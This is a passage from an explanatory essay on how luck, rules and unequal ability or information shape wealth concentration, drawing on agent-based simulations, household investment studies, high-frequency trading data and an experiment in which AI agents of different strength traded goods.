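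Some investors can still end up with better information than others. Farboodi and Veldkamp mention brokers that sell data on their customers' orders to hedge funds, which then trade against customers they presume to be uninformed. Access to order data can thus become an information advantage, and a broker whose customers use millions of trading agents would have a lot of this data at little extra cost.

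## Ability and luck in simulated economies

In a simulation, a researcher can set how much each agent can find out and then see which agents become rich. But unequal wealth at the end doesn't prove that differences in ability caused it, since even the identical clones in Qian's experiment ended up unequal. To attribute inequality to ability, the researcher has to know how unequal the same simulated world would become if all agents were equally able.

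### Sugarscape

The best-known simulation of this kind is Sugarscape, from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Agents wander over a grid and gather sugar, which is both their food and their wealth. The web page *Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape* lists the rules of the version that they used to study wealth:

- The landscape has 50 by 50 cells, and its edges wrap around. Each cell can hold up to four units of sugar. The richest cells form two peaks with a valley between them, and a desert surrounds both. Sugar grows back by one unit per step.
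- Each of the 250 agents starts at a random place with 5 to 25 units of sugar.
- Each agent can see between one and six cells away, but only along its row and column.
- Each agent consumes between one and four units per step.
- On its turn, an agent moves to the free cell with the most sugar that it can see, choosing the nearest if several are tied, and takes all the sugar there.
- An agent dies when its sugar runs out or when it reaches its maximum age, which is between 60 and 100 steps. A new agent with random traits replaces it.

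In a textbook replication, Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, the distribution of wealth stabilized after about 200 steps. The median agent had about 20 units, a quarter of agents had more than about 40, and the richest had more than 150.

Vision is the trait closest to an information advantage, but consumption and age also contribute to these gaps. No cell holds more than four units, so an agent that consumes four per step can never save anything, while one that consumes one can save up to three per step. Even if all agents lived for 80 steps, started with nothing and saved at the same rate, the Gini coefficient would be 0.33, because older agents would have saved for longer.

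Vision has diminishing returns, like searching for prices. An agent that sees one cell away can choose among five cells, including its own, and one that sees six cells away can choose among 25. If each cell held a random amount between zero and four units, the best cell in view would average 3.33 units for the short-sighted agent and 3.85 for the far-sighted agent, only 15% more. But if both consume three units per step, the far-sighted agent saves 2.5 times as much.

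Savings in Sugarscape earn no return. A rich agent gathers sugar no faster than a poor one with the same traits in the same place, so wealth gaps add up but don't compound, and they disappear when the agent dies. This makes the model poorly suited to studying agents that reinvest.

### Changing vision and removing differences

Impullitti and Rebmann (2002), in *An Agent-Based Model of Wealth Distribution*, found that the Gini coefficient in a similar hunter-gatherer model was lower when agents' average vision was higher. This fits the idea that more information for everyone reduces inequality. Because the result concerns average vision, it doesn't settle what happens when some agents see farther than others.

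Inequality in Sugarscape also seems to persist under many changes to the rules. Epstein said in Tyson (1997), *Artificial Societies*, that highly skewed wealth appeared in run after run. Quang, Jung and colleagues (2018) report in *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* that inequality remains when researchers change how much agents consume or how much sugar they start with. Because inequality appears under such varied conditions, it is weak evidence that any single trait is important.

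In *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality in Simple Artificial Societies*, Stevenson (2021) removed the differences. Every agent sees six cells away and consumes three units per step, and every cell can hold four units. The simulation starts with one agent, and agents reproduce instead of being replaced to keep the population fixed.

Wealth was still very unequal. In a version where agents reproduced quickly but the population stayed stable, the Gini coefficient averaged 0.69 over 100 runs. However, the population was crowded and its reserves were tiny. About 860 agents shared a surplus of about 500 units, so the average agent had saved a fifth of what it consumed in one step.

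Large fortunes went to the founders, the agents born before the land filled up, although they were no better at finding sugar than anyone else. When agents reproduced slowly, the effects of this head start took more than 35,000 steps to fade. An AI agent that enters a market before its rivals could likewise become rich without being better informed.

Inheritance can further weaken the connection between wealth and ability. When Epstein and Axtell let agents leave sugar to their offspring, average vision fell over time, because an inheritance kept short-sighted agents alive.

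Comparisons between versions of Sugarscape need some caution. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, found that researchers disagree about what some of the rules mean. The original program also moves agents one at a time, and moving them all at once gives different results.

### Fair coin tosses that favour the rich

The yard-sale model is simpler still, with no land, ageing or consumption. Two agents meet at random and bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss. If the coin is fair, neither gains on average, but *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (Moukarzel, 2011) shows that one agent eventually ends up with all the wealth.

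Suppose one agent has $100 and the other has $900. They bet 20% of the poorer agent's wealth each time, and the poorer agent alternately wins and loses.

| Tosses so far | Last result for the poorer agent | Poorer agent has | Richer agent has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100.00 | $900.00 |
| 1 | win | $120.00 | $880.00 |
| 2 | loss | $96.00 | $904.00 |
| 3 | win | $115.20 | $884.80 |
| 4 | loss | $92.16 | $907.84 |
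| 100 | loss | $12.99 | $987.01 |

The poorer agent wins half of the tosses and loses 87% of its money. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, so a win and a loss, in either order, reduce its wealth by 4%. The bet is still fair on average. If the agent starts with $100, after two tosses it has $144, $96, $96 or $64, with equal probability. These amounts average $100, but three of the four are losses.

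The poorer agent bets $20, or 20% of its wealth, without any advantage, which by Kelly's formula gives it a growth rate of −0.020 per toss. The richer agent also bets $20, but this is only 2.2% of its wealth, so its growth rate is about 80 times closer to zero.

How long this takes depends heavily on the stake. Moukarzel's approximation implies that if 100 agents bet 20% each time, the richest will have half the wealth after about 3,400 trades per agent. If they bet 1%, it takes about 1.4 million. *The Kinetics of Wealth and the Origin of the Pareto Law* (2012) also reports that wealth drifts towards a shrinking minority, both in simulations of individual agents and in equations for the whole population.

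The result also depends on whose wealth sets the stake. Moukarzel argues that the poorer agent's wealth should set it, because nobody would willingly risk far more than they could win. In an earlier model by Angle, the loser gives up a fraction of its own wealth. With a fair coin, this favours the poorer agent, because it stands to lose less than it could win, and one agent does not end up with all the wealth.

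Giving the poorer agent better odds can also prevent the collapse. The table applies Moukarzel's formula for the chance of winning that it needs.

| Fraction of the poorer agent's wealth at stake | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 55.0% |
| 50% | 63.1% |

If the poorer agent wins 60% of the time and the stake is 20%, the stake Kelly's formula recommends for that advantage, wealth settles into a stable distribution with a Gini coefficient of 0.5. But in this model the advantage always goes to whichever agent is poorer at the time. A real information advantage stays with the same agent as it grows rich, so it would not limit concentration in this way.

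*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a forum post, predicts a similar outcome for AI investors. It argues that if equally capable agents manage everyone's money, those that get lucky early will buy their way into industries that newcomers can't afford to enter, and eventually own almost everything. The yard-sale model supports the claim that equal ability doesn't prevent concentration. The post also assumes that an AI company never becomes too large to run well, because agents can copy themselves, and that it can always find another market to reinvest in. The assumption about markets matters more, since in Kyle's model an insider's profit from trading any one stock stops rising with its wealth beyond some point.

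### Looking for talent in the distribution of wealth

In *Investment Talent and the Pareto Wealth Distribution* (2003), Moshe Levy and Haim Levy try to infer how much talent matters from how wealth is distributed. They model investors whose wealth has a lower limit and is multiplied by a random return each period. If everyone's returns come from the same distribution, large fortunes follow Pareto's law, meaning that the number of people with more than w dollars is proportional to 1/w^α for some constant α. If investors differ in talent, the distribution departs from this law. Actual large fortunes fit Pareto's law well, so Levy and Levy conclude that luck accounts for most of the inequality among the rich.

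This inference is weak because the distribution of wealth at the top can look almost the same when investors differ in talent. Suppose half of investors are average, with an α of 2.5, and half are talented, with an α of 1.5, where a lower α means that more of them become very rich. Talented investors then make up 91% of those with more than ten times the minimum wealth and 99% of those with more than 100 times. The richest fit Pareto's law almost perfectly because nearly all of them are talented. A good fit therefore suggests that the very rich are about equally talented, but they could all be more talented than everyone else.

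*Talent versus Luck* (2018), by Alessandro Pluchino, Alessio Biondo and Andrea Rapisarda, gives each agent a known talent instead. The model simulates 1,000 agents over 40-year careers. Talent averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every agent starts with 10 units of capital. Agents stay in one place while lucky and unlucky events drift around them. An unlucky event halves an agent's capital, and a lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to the agent's talent.

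In the run that the paper describes in detail, the richest agent ended with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, ended with less than one unit. Pluchino and his co-authors conclude that the most talented people are rarely the most successful, and that moderately talented but lucky people often overtake them.

However, talent has very little influence under these rules. If an agent experiences ten events, each equally likely to be lucky or unlucky, an extra 0.1 of talent adds half a doubling of capital on average, while luck has a standard deviation of about 2.8 doublings. Talent accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the logarithm of wealth. The effect of talent grows in proportion to the number of events, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The two would therefore be equal after about 300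 events, which an agent that bets once a day would reach within a year.

The model also leaves out exploration. Its agents cannot search for opportunities or avoid bad events, which are the main things better information would help them do.

### When a successful strategy spreads

In *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, Brewer and Ratan (2017) asked whether a market makes profits more unequal than economic theory predicts. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and anyone can accept an offer. Each simulated market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and each trader could exchange up to three units. Standard theory predicted equal profits for everyone in one market and a Gini coefficient of 0.17 in the other.

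Some traders made random offers, except that they could not trade at a loss. The rest were snipers, which waited for others to make offers and accepted one only if it was unusually good or if the bid and asking price were close. Near the end of the trading period, snipers took any profitable deal. The sniper strategy had beaten 29 others in a tournament reported in 1993.

The table shows averages over 10,000 periods in the market where theory predicted equal profits.

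| Snipers | Share of possible profit that traders earned | Average Gini coefficient in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 96% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 76% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 95% | 7% | 0.95 |

In the first row, all traders had the same prospects, so only luck made their profits within a single period unequal. When Brewer and Ratan added up each trader's profits over all 10,000 periods, the inequality nearly vanished. Luck cancelled out because every period started afresh, whereas in the yard-sale model it never does because agents bet a fraction of what they have.

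Inequality lasted when many of the traders were snipers. When at least half were, accumulated profits were more unequal than theory predicted in both markets, though the paper's conclusion puts the threshold at 20%. Snipers did well when they were rare, but when they made up about 20% or more of the traders, they earned less than the random traders in the market with equal prospects.

Snipers only accept offers, so they can't trade with one another. When 95% of traders are snipers, the remaining buyer and seller can make at most six trades in total, compared with about 40 in a normal period. At least 32 of the 40 traders then earn nothing, which alone puts the Gini coefficient at 0.8 or more.

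A strategy's success can look like superior ability but depend on how few others use it. If many AI agents waited for someone else to name a price, profits could become very unequal without going to the most sophisticated agents.

### A town of 100 language-model agents

The agents in these models follow a few fixed rules. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) instead used 100 agents that run on language models, in a simulated town based on a district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and the program recorded every payment. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

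To find out what drives the economy, the researchers repeated runs with one thing changed. In some they removed the agents' tools for storing and searching memories. In others they replaced the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

| Outcome | Change without memory | Change with the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | +0.4% | +5.8% |
| Median wealth | −4.1% | −22.9% |
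| Share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking | −9.0% | +62.4% |
| Failure rate of economic actions | −4.4% | +110.4% |

Changing the model affected every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, and for each outcome the differences across nine pairs of runs all went in the same direction. Removing memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, although slightly fewer invitations to talk failed. The memory test was weak because, with only six pairs of runs, a result could be statistically significant only if all six changed in the same direction. Memory may therefore matter more than the table suggests.

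The experiment provides little evidence about information advantages because all 100 agents in a run used the same model and had the same memory tools. It compares whole towns rather than better and less informed agents within a town. The difference between models is also hard to attribute to knowledge, since gpt-oss-20b failed twice as often at basic economic actions. Regmi and colleagues had planned to vary how far agents could see, which would have been closer to a test of information, but they dropped this when they moved to running the models on their own computers, so every agent could see 80 metres.

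Over two weeks, agents' starting position mattered far more than anything they did. The correlation between their starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96 in the two-week runs, 0.83 in four 12-week runs and 0.75 in a single 26-week run. Wealth was also slightly less concentrated at the end of the longest run, when the richest 10% of agents held 51% of the money, compared with 58% in the two-week runs.

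To isolate the effect of luck, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 13 simulated days, these agents still had 97% of this lead over the others. The lead barely changed because the agents rarely spent or invested the money. A better-informed agent would also have few chances to compound its gains in an economy like this.

Measured wealth concentration depends on whether money held by businesses counts as their owners' wealth. When tourists arrived 12 times as often, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but wages and the Gini coefficient among agents barely changed. That coefficient covers only the agents' personal balances, and most of the extra revenue stayed in business accounts. Counting that money as the owners' wealth could have shown a large increase in concentration, caused by business ownership rather than better information.

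### How to separate ability from luck

A convincing simulation would run the same world in three versions, many times each, with the same starting wealth:

- All agents have equal ability. Any inequality comes from luck and the rules.
- Agents differ in ability, which the researcher hands out at random. Any extra inequality comes from ability.
- Agents differ in ability, but the researcher reassigns it halfway through. This shows whether wealth follows ability or stays with the early winners.

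The earlier betting pool with two agents shows what to expect. The table gives the ratio of A's wealth to B's in a typical run.

| Version | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 75% sensors | 1 | 1 |
| A has a 90% sensor and B a 75% sensor | 115 | 13,000 |
| The same, but they swap sensors after round 20 | 115 | 1 |

Single runs can be misleading. Even when both agents have 75% sensors, in 58% of runs one is at least nine times as rich as the other after 20 rounds.

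The third version is the most useful for the larger question. In the simple pool, B catches up in 20 rounds because A's wealth doesn't protect it once it has lost the better sensor. If B failed to catch up in a richer simulation, something other than current ability would be keeping A ahead. For example, A might use its wealth to buy back its lost accuracy, as Arrow's model suggests. Researchers could test this in the town economy by letting some agents see 400 metres instead of 80 and swapping the ranges halfway through, but the agents would first have to start investing their money.

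## Evidence from household investors and automated trading

Researchers can follow real investors for years to see whether the same ones keep earning more, though they can't swap those investors' abilities halfway through their lives. Scandinavian tax records make it possible to follow whole populations this way, and stock exchanges keep detailed records of what trading programs do.

### Persistent differences in Norway

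Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, used the tax records of all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. Norway taxed wealth, so the records show what people owned as well as what they earned, and banks and other third parties supplied most of the figures. After inflation, the average return on net worth was 3.8% a year when weighted by wealth. The unweighted average was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

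People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th percentile, or 10 points higher after tax. Much of this gap comes from debt, because people at the 10th percentile owed more than they owned. Fagereng and colleagues calculate the return by subtracting interest payments from the income on a person's assets and dividing the result by the value of the assets. Someone with $10,000 in assets that earn 2% and $40,000 of debt at 5% interest therefore has a return of −18%. A debt-free millionaire whose assets also earn 2% has a return of 2%, so their returns differ by 20 points even though they are equally skilled investors.

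For financial assets alone, the gap was much smaller. The average return rose from −0.44% at the 10th percentile of financial wealth to 1.15% at the 90th. If a gap of 1.6 points lasted for 30 years, the ratio of the richer person's wealth to the poorer person's would increase by a factor of about 1.6.

To measure persistence, Fagereng and colleagues first predicted each person's return from their wealth, the risks they took, their education and other observable traits. These traits explained a third of the variation. Adding a constant for each person, which captures whatever made their returns higher or lower year after year, raised the share explained to a half. The constants had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, the same as the spread of returns in the main case of Wossnig's simulation.

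However, 5 points may be the wrong comparison for agents that trade securities. Running a good company is a different advantage from picking good shares, and the persistent differences had a standard deviation of 50 points for private businesses but only 1.3 points for financial wealth.

Early leads in wealth did not always last. Among people in the poorest tenth of the population in 2004, 21% of business owners reached the richest tenth within 11 years, compared with 7% of those who didn't own a business. High returns also passed only weakly from parents to children. If a parent's returns were persistently 10 points above average, the child's were only about 1.3 points above average.

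### What bank deposits reveal

Because higher returns may be a reward for taking more risk, Fagereng and colleagues looked at bank deposits below about $260,000, which the Norwegian government fully insured. Returns on these deposits still differed persistently between people. People with more education and people with persistently high returns tended to use banks that paid more, which suggests that some savers were better at finding good accounts.

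Banks' interest rates had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points after adjusting for the kinds of accounts and customers they had. An extra 0.9 points earns $450 a year on a $50,000 deposit but only $45 on a $5,000 deposit, so wealthier savers have more reason to search for a better bank.

Deposit size mattered more than education. By the study's estimates, a deposit ten times as large earned about 0.86 percentage points more, while five more years of schooling added only 0.06 points. Many banks openly pay higher rates on larger balances, so wealthy customers have an advantage even if they know no more than other savers. A program that compares banks could help small savers find the best rates available to them, but it could not get them the rates reserved for large deposits.

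Low interest might also be a hidden payment for banking services, but Fagereng and colleagues doubt this because Norwegian banks charge for transactions separately. To check whether banks simply paid more to valuable customers, the researchers accounted for customers' total wealth and any large loans they had at the bank. They still found persistent differences between people.

### Rich Swedes take more risk

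Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Rich Pickings?*, using Swedish records for 2000 to 2007. They estimated each household's expected return from the kinds of assets it held. The table shows how much this expected return on households' total assets, before subtracting debt, exceeded the return on a safe investment.

| Position by net worth | Expected excess return per year |
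|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | 2.2% |
| Top 10% to top 5% | 4.9% |
| Top 1% to top 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Top 0.01% | 7.9% |

Bach and colleagues attribute most of this gradient to systematic risk, the risk that investors can't remove by spreading their money, such as a general fall in share prices. They found no evidence that rich households picked better shares or earned unusually high returns on private companies once risk was taken into account. Richer US charitable foundations also earned more over 28 years, but their exposure to the stock market fully explained their returns.

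The richest households also took a great deal of risk specific to the few companies they owned. In the top 0.01%, this risk gave the annual return on net worth a standard deviation of 27.5%, compared with 6% in the ninth decile. Volatility lowers the growth rate by roughly half the variance, which is 3.8 percentage points a year for the top group. This reduces their expected excess return of 8.3% to growth of about 4.5%. In the ninth decile, an expected return of up to 5% corresponds to growth of up to 4.8%.

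By this rough calculation, the wealth of a typical household at the very top grows no faster than that of one far below it, despite a much higher average return. Including market risk would reduce growth at the top further. Luck also matters much more at the top. If the risks included in the calculation are independent from year to year, a household in the top 0.01% whose luck is one standard deviation above average has 4.5 times as much wealth after 30 years as a typical household in that group. In the ninth decile, a household with the same luck has only 1.4 times as much as a typical one.

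Bach and colleagues also compared twins and found that the richer twin tended to have the higher expected return. The relationship was as strong within pairs of twins as in the whole population, so upbringing alone can't explain why the wealthy take more risk. The richer twin may take more risk because of being rich, or may have become richer by taking risks.

Part of the disagreement with the Norwegian study is about measurement:

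- Fagereng and colleagues use the returns people actually earned. These include luck, which takes many years to average out. Bach and colleagues estimate expected returns instead, but this method gives everyone who holds the same share the same return, so it can miss skill in choosing when to buy and sell.
- The Norwegian study values private companies largely from tax records, while the Swedish one estimates what they would sell for.
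- The Swedish study counts free banking services as part of the return on deposits, which reduces differences between savers.
- Norwegian households held shares and funds worth only 7.6% of the country's output on average, compared with 34.3% in Sweden. Stock-market risk therefore had less influence on Norwegian returns.

The two results are compatible if small differences in knowledge affect returns at ordinary levels of wealth and risk is the main influence on returns among the richest, but neither study measured what investors knew. In Sweden, returns alone explained most of the change in the share of wealth held by the richest, so the gains seem to have stayed invested long enough to affect that share, whatever produced them.

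### Why small Indian accounts fell behind

Better diversification can also make richer investors' wealth grow faster, even if they know nothing about the companies they invest in. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30% each year, for an average return of 10%. An investor who holds only this share has a growth rate of 0.024. Splitting the money evenly each year between two such shares that move independently keeps the average return at 10% but raises the growth rate to 0.060.

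*Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?* (Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish, 2019) found this pattern in a random sample of 200,000 Indian share accounts from 2002 to 2011. The table compares accounts by size. Returns are monthly averages minus the return on government bills, and growth is the average logarithmic return.

| Account size | Shares of different companies | Average return | Volatility | Growth |
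|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth | 1.6 | 2.99% | 23.7% | 0.72% |
| Fifth tenth | 4.8 | 1.83% | 13.6% | 0.94% |
| Largest tenth | 28.9 | 1.70% | 11.0% | 1.10% |

The smallest accounts had the highest average return but grew more slowly than the largest ones. The smallest accounts were also lucky, because small companies and cheap shares did unusually well in India during this period. If such shares had earned their long-run global returns, the largest accounts would have grown 2.15 points a month faster than the smallest. Removing apparent skill at picking shares reduces this gap only to 1.57 points, so most of it comes from differences in diversification and in the kinds of shares people held.

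Inequality rose sharply. An account at the 10th percentile shrank from $71 to $60, while one at the 90th percentile grew from $7,274 to $19,258. Differences in returns accounted for 84% of the increase in inequality, measured as the variance of log account size. Slightly more than half of that 84% came from the spread of returns between investors, most of which was due to luck in poorly diversified accounts. The rest came from larger accounts growing faster.

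The evidence that larger investors picked better shares is weak. After adjusting for the kinds of shares they held, the largest accounts earned 0.57 points a month more than the smallest, but the standard error was 0.46 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A cheap index fund would therefore have helped small Indian investors more than better forecasts would have. The same could be true of AI agents that each put most of their money into one promising investment. But Campbell and colleagues studied only directly held shares, so their 84% figure applies to inequality between share accounts, not inequality in total wealth.

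### A model of unequal investors

None of these studies observed how much information investors had. In *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*, Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2015) instead modeled a market in which some investors can process more information than others, then checked whether the model reproduced changes in the United States.

The model has one safe asset and several risky ones, some more volatile than others. Each investor can obtain a limited amount of information, K, measured by mutual information. If an investor spends it all on one asset, the remaining variance of that asset's payoff is

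e^(−2K) × original variance

The precision of the investor's forecast is therefore multiplied by e^(2K), so the same percentage growth in K is much more valuable to someone who already has a lot of it. The table shows the values that Kacperczyk and colleagues used for two periods.

| | Sophisticated investors: K | Precision multiplied by | Other investors: K | Precision multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
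| 1989–2000 | 0.598 | 3.3 | 0.060 | 1.13 |
| 2001–2012 | 1.654 | 27 | 0.165 | 1.39 |

Sophisticated investors have ten times the capacity of the others in both periods, but the ratio between the two groups' precision rises from about 3 to about 20.

Prices add to the effect because, as sophisticated investors learn more, they buy more of the risky assets and push up their prices. Other investors then expect lower returns from these assets, so they move towards safer ones, which earn less on average. Sophisticated investors start with the most volatile assets, where information is worth most, and later move into less volatile ones.

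### How well the model fits

Kacperczyk and colleagues calibrated the model to the US stock market in 1989–2000. They counted mutual funds, hedge funds and other investment firms as sophisticated, and shareholders missing from a database of institutional holdings, including individual investors, as unsophisticated. They put banks, insurers and pension funds in neither group. Sophisticated investors earned 13.4% a year on their shares and unsophisticated ones 10.4%. The model produced a gap of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3 in the data, and about 80% of the model's gap came from shifting money towards assets about to do well. However, the gap in the data isn't adjusted for risk, and the Swedish results show how much of such a gap risk can explain.

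A better test is the order in which sophisticated investors bought shares. Their ownership rose first in the most volatile shares and later in less volatile ones, as the model predicted. Differences in willingness to take risks would not produce this pattern in the model. Higher trading costs are also unlikely to explain small investors' retreat, because trading costs fell and brokerage accounts became more common among small investors.

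Kacperczyk and colleagues studied inequality using a survey of US households. They looked only at households that took part in financial markets, about a third of the sample, and compared the richest tenth with the poorest half. The richer group's average income from interest, dividends and realised capital gains was 61 times the poorer group's in 1989 and 129 times the poorer group's in 2013.

The model predicted that this ratio would grow by 134%, more than the 109% in the data. But nobody had measured the two groups' information. The researchers assumed that richer households could process 38 times as much because they had 38 times as much financial wealth, whereas the earlier comparison of stock returns had used a ratio of ten. They also assumed that information capacity grew at the same rate as the stock market.

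The results also depend on other assumptions. With one risky asset instead of several, the predicted growth in inequality was about 40% as large. Predicted inequality also grew more slowly if each gain in precision cost the same amount, as in Arrow's model, rather than becoming easier as precision increased. If investors could read the information in prices for free, the gap between the two groups narrowed but didn't disappear.

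The model also tests whether inequality can grow without wealth buying more and more information. In the main version, both groups' capacity grows at the same rate, so inequality increases because of the gap they started with. Letting each group's capacity grow with its own investment returns increased inequality only slightly. Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens's 2014 draft had included this feedback and predicted that inequality would grow by 107% between 1989 and 2010, compared with 90% in the data. A large initial advantage and better technology for everyone can therefore be enough to increase inequality, even if reinvesting profits in information adds little.

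Wealth gaps between the two groups were close to what they would have been if households had reinvested all their income from capital and saved nothing else. This is consistent with the gains compounding, but the survey covers different households each time, so it can't show whether the same families remained wealthier.

### Speed races in London

High-frequency trading firms use programs that react to news within millionths of a second. The news is often public, so the firms compete on speed rather than accuracy. For example, if the price of a contract on the whole stock market jumps in Chicago, related shares in London become too cheap. Some programs race to buy them at the old price, while the programs selling them race to cancel their offers.

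*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only successful orders, so they leave out the traders who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the exchange about shares in the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

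The stock of each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races per day, or roughly one a minute. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 4% of the time, the winner's message arrived after the loser's because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner would have lost money, judging by prices one second later. But races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. At £2 each, 537 races a day in each of 100 shares would be worth about £27 million over 250 trading days. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms compete for about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

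A few firms dominated the races:

| Firms | Share of race wins | Share of race losses |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 55% | 66% |
| Top 6 | 82% | 87% |

The leading firms accounted for an even larger share of lost races than of won races, so they led partly because they entered so many and partly because they were fast. The top six also did about 80% of the buying and selling at outdated prices but provided only 42% of the offers that others traded against, so much of the money moved from other market participants to these firms.

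Even so, the 82% is a share of race wins, not of wealth, and total race profits were only about 0.0042% of all trading volume, or £42 for every £1 million traded. If about a fifth of that volume was in races, a firm that won races for £100 million of shares would have made roughly £19,000 before paying for staff and equipment.

Investors bear some of the cost because traders who might lose such races offer worse prices to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races, for example by holding frequent auctions instead of trading continuously, would reduce this cost of trading by 17%.

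### Being faster than the next firm

A firm's speed matters only relative to its rivals' speed. Suppose the races in a market are worth £10 million a year, and a faster connection costs £3 million a year. Two equally fast firms split the races evenly, but if one is faster, it wins them all.

| | Rival keeps the old connection | Rival buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the old connection | £5 million | £0 |
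| Firm buys the faster one | £7 million | £2 million |

Each firm does better by buying the faster connection, whatever its rival does, so both buy it and earn £2 million each instead of £5 million. If a third firm enters with the same connection, each earns about £0.3 million. A fourth would lose money. The three firms would make all the trades in these races, but they would spend £9 million of the £10 million on connections.

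Real firms have spent money on microwave links, cables across oceans, specialised hardware and sites next to exchanges, and by 2021 dedicated satellite links were in the news. The $5 billion that firms compete for is measured before these costs, so it doesn't show how much profit they have left to reinvest. Reinvesting in more trades would also have limits, because a race for a few hundred shares is worth the same to a firm with £1 million as to one with £1 billion, even though the richer firm can buy faster equipment.

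Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, found that differences in relative speed accounted for large differences in trading performance. When firms rose in the speed ranking after upgrading their equipment at the exchange, their performance improved. This is stronger evidence for the value of speed than a comparison of fast and slow firms, because those firms could also differ in skill. Speed helped firms act on news before it became worthless and manage their risks better.

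An earlier version of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reports that concentration remained high over five years and that the leading firms' share of revenue and trading volume did not decline. New firms were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. This suggests that established firms were hard to displace. However, a firm with a better connection can still overtake a leader, and stable concentration could hide changes in who led. The nine weeks of London data are too short to settle this.

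High-frequency trading therefore only partly resembles total concentration. A few firms can win most of the races for years, but the prize is limited and they spend part of it on staying ahead. In the betting pool, by contrast, the better-informed agent could stake its whole fortune in every round.

### Blockchains and prediction markets

On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, transactions often wait in public view before someone groups them into a block. A bot that sees a large purchase waiting can buy first, let the purchase raise the price, and then sell. It profits from trading early, and it can pay the people who assemble the block to put its trades in the order it needs.

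If two equally capable bots spot the same opportunity, they each bid nearly all of its value to win it, like the two equally rich investors who wanted the same dataset, so most of the gain goes to whoever assembles the block. A bot keeps a sizeable profit only while its method is better than its rivals', and a rival that finds a better method can replace it.

A trading bot's wealth may hardly matter. For some trades, it can borrow the money and repay it within a single transaction, so a newcomer with little capital can compete with a rich rival. Reinvested profits can pay for better software, but they can't increase the size of the pending purchase the bot is trading on.

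Programs can profit in two ways in prediction markets, where traders can buy one contract that pays $1 if an event happens and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the two contracts cost 48 and 49 cents, a program that buys both gains 3 cents whatever the outcome, before fees. The first program to notice this can profit, but the opportunity disappears once prices adjust. A program can also profit by forecasting the event more accurately than other traders, an advantage that can last until rivals improve their forecasts.

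Trade counts can be a misleading measure of who earns the most. A program that makes 100,000 trades with an average profit of a tenth of a cent earns $100. A person who pays 40 cents each for 10,000 contracts that pay $1 if an event happens earns $6,000 when it does, which is 98% of the combined profit from a tiny share of the trades.

The person may have been lucky. If 10,000 people each make ten even bets with no special knowledge, about ten of them will win all ten. A ranking of the most profitable accounts would put these people at the top, so a fair test requires identifying the leaders first and then measuring their results on later bets.

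## Trading experiments with AI agents of unequal ability

Experiments can separate the effect of an agent's ability from luck by randomly assigning people better or worse agents and comparing what they earn. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such an experiment with real people and real goods.

### Project Deal

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees in San Francisco each received a budget of $100 in December 2025. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers shaped the instructions for their agents. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun.

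Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants learned only after a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. They then exchanged the goods that its agents had traded in 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

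The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
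| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. In the real market, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, switching from Haiku to Opus would get a person about $14 in total from better prices, plus the value of the two extra deals.

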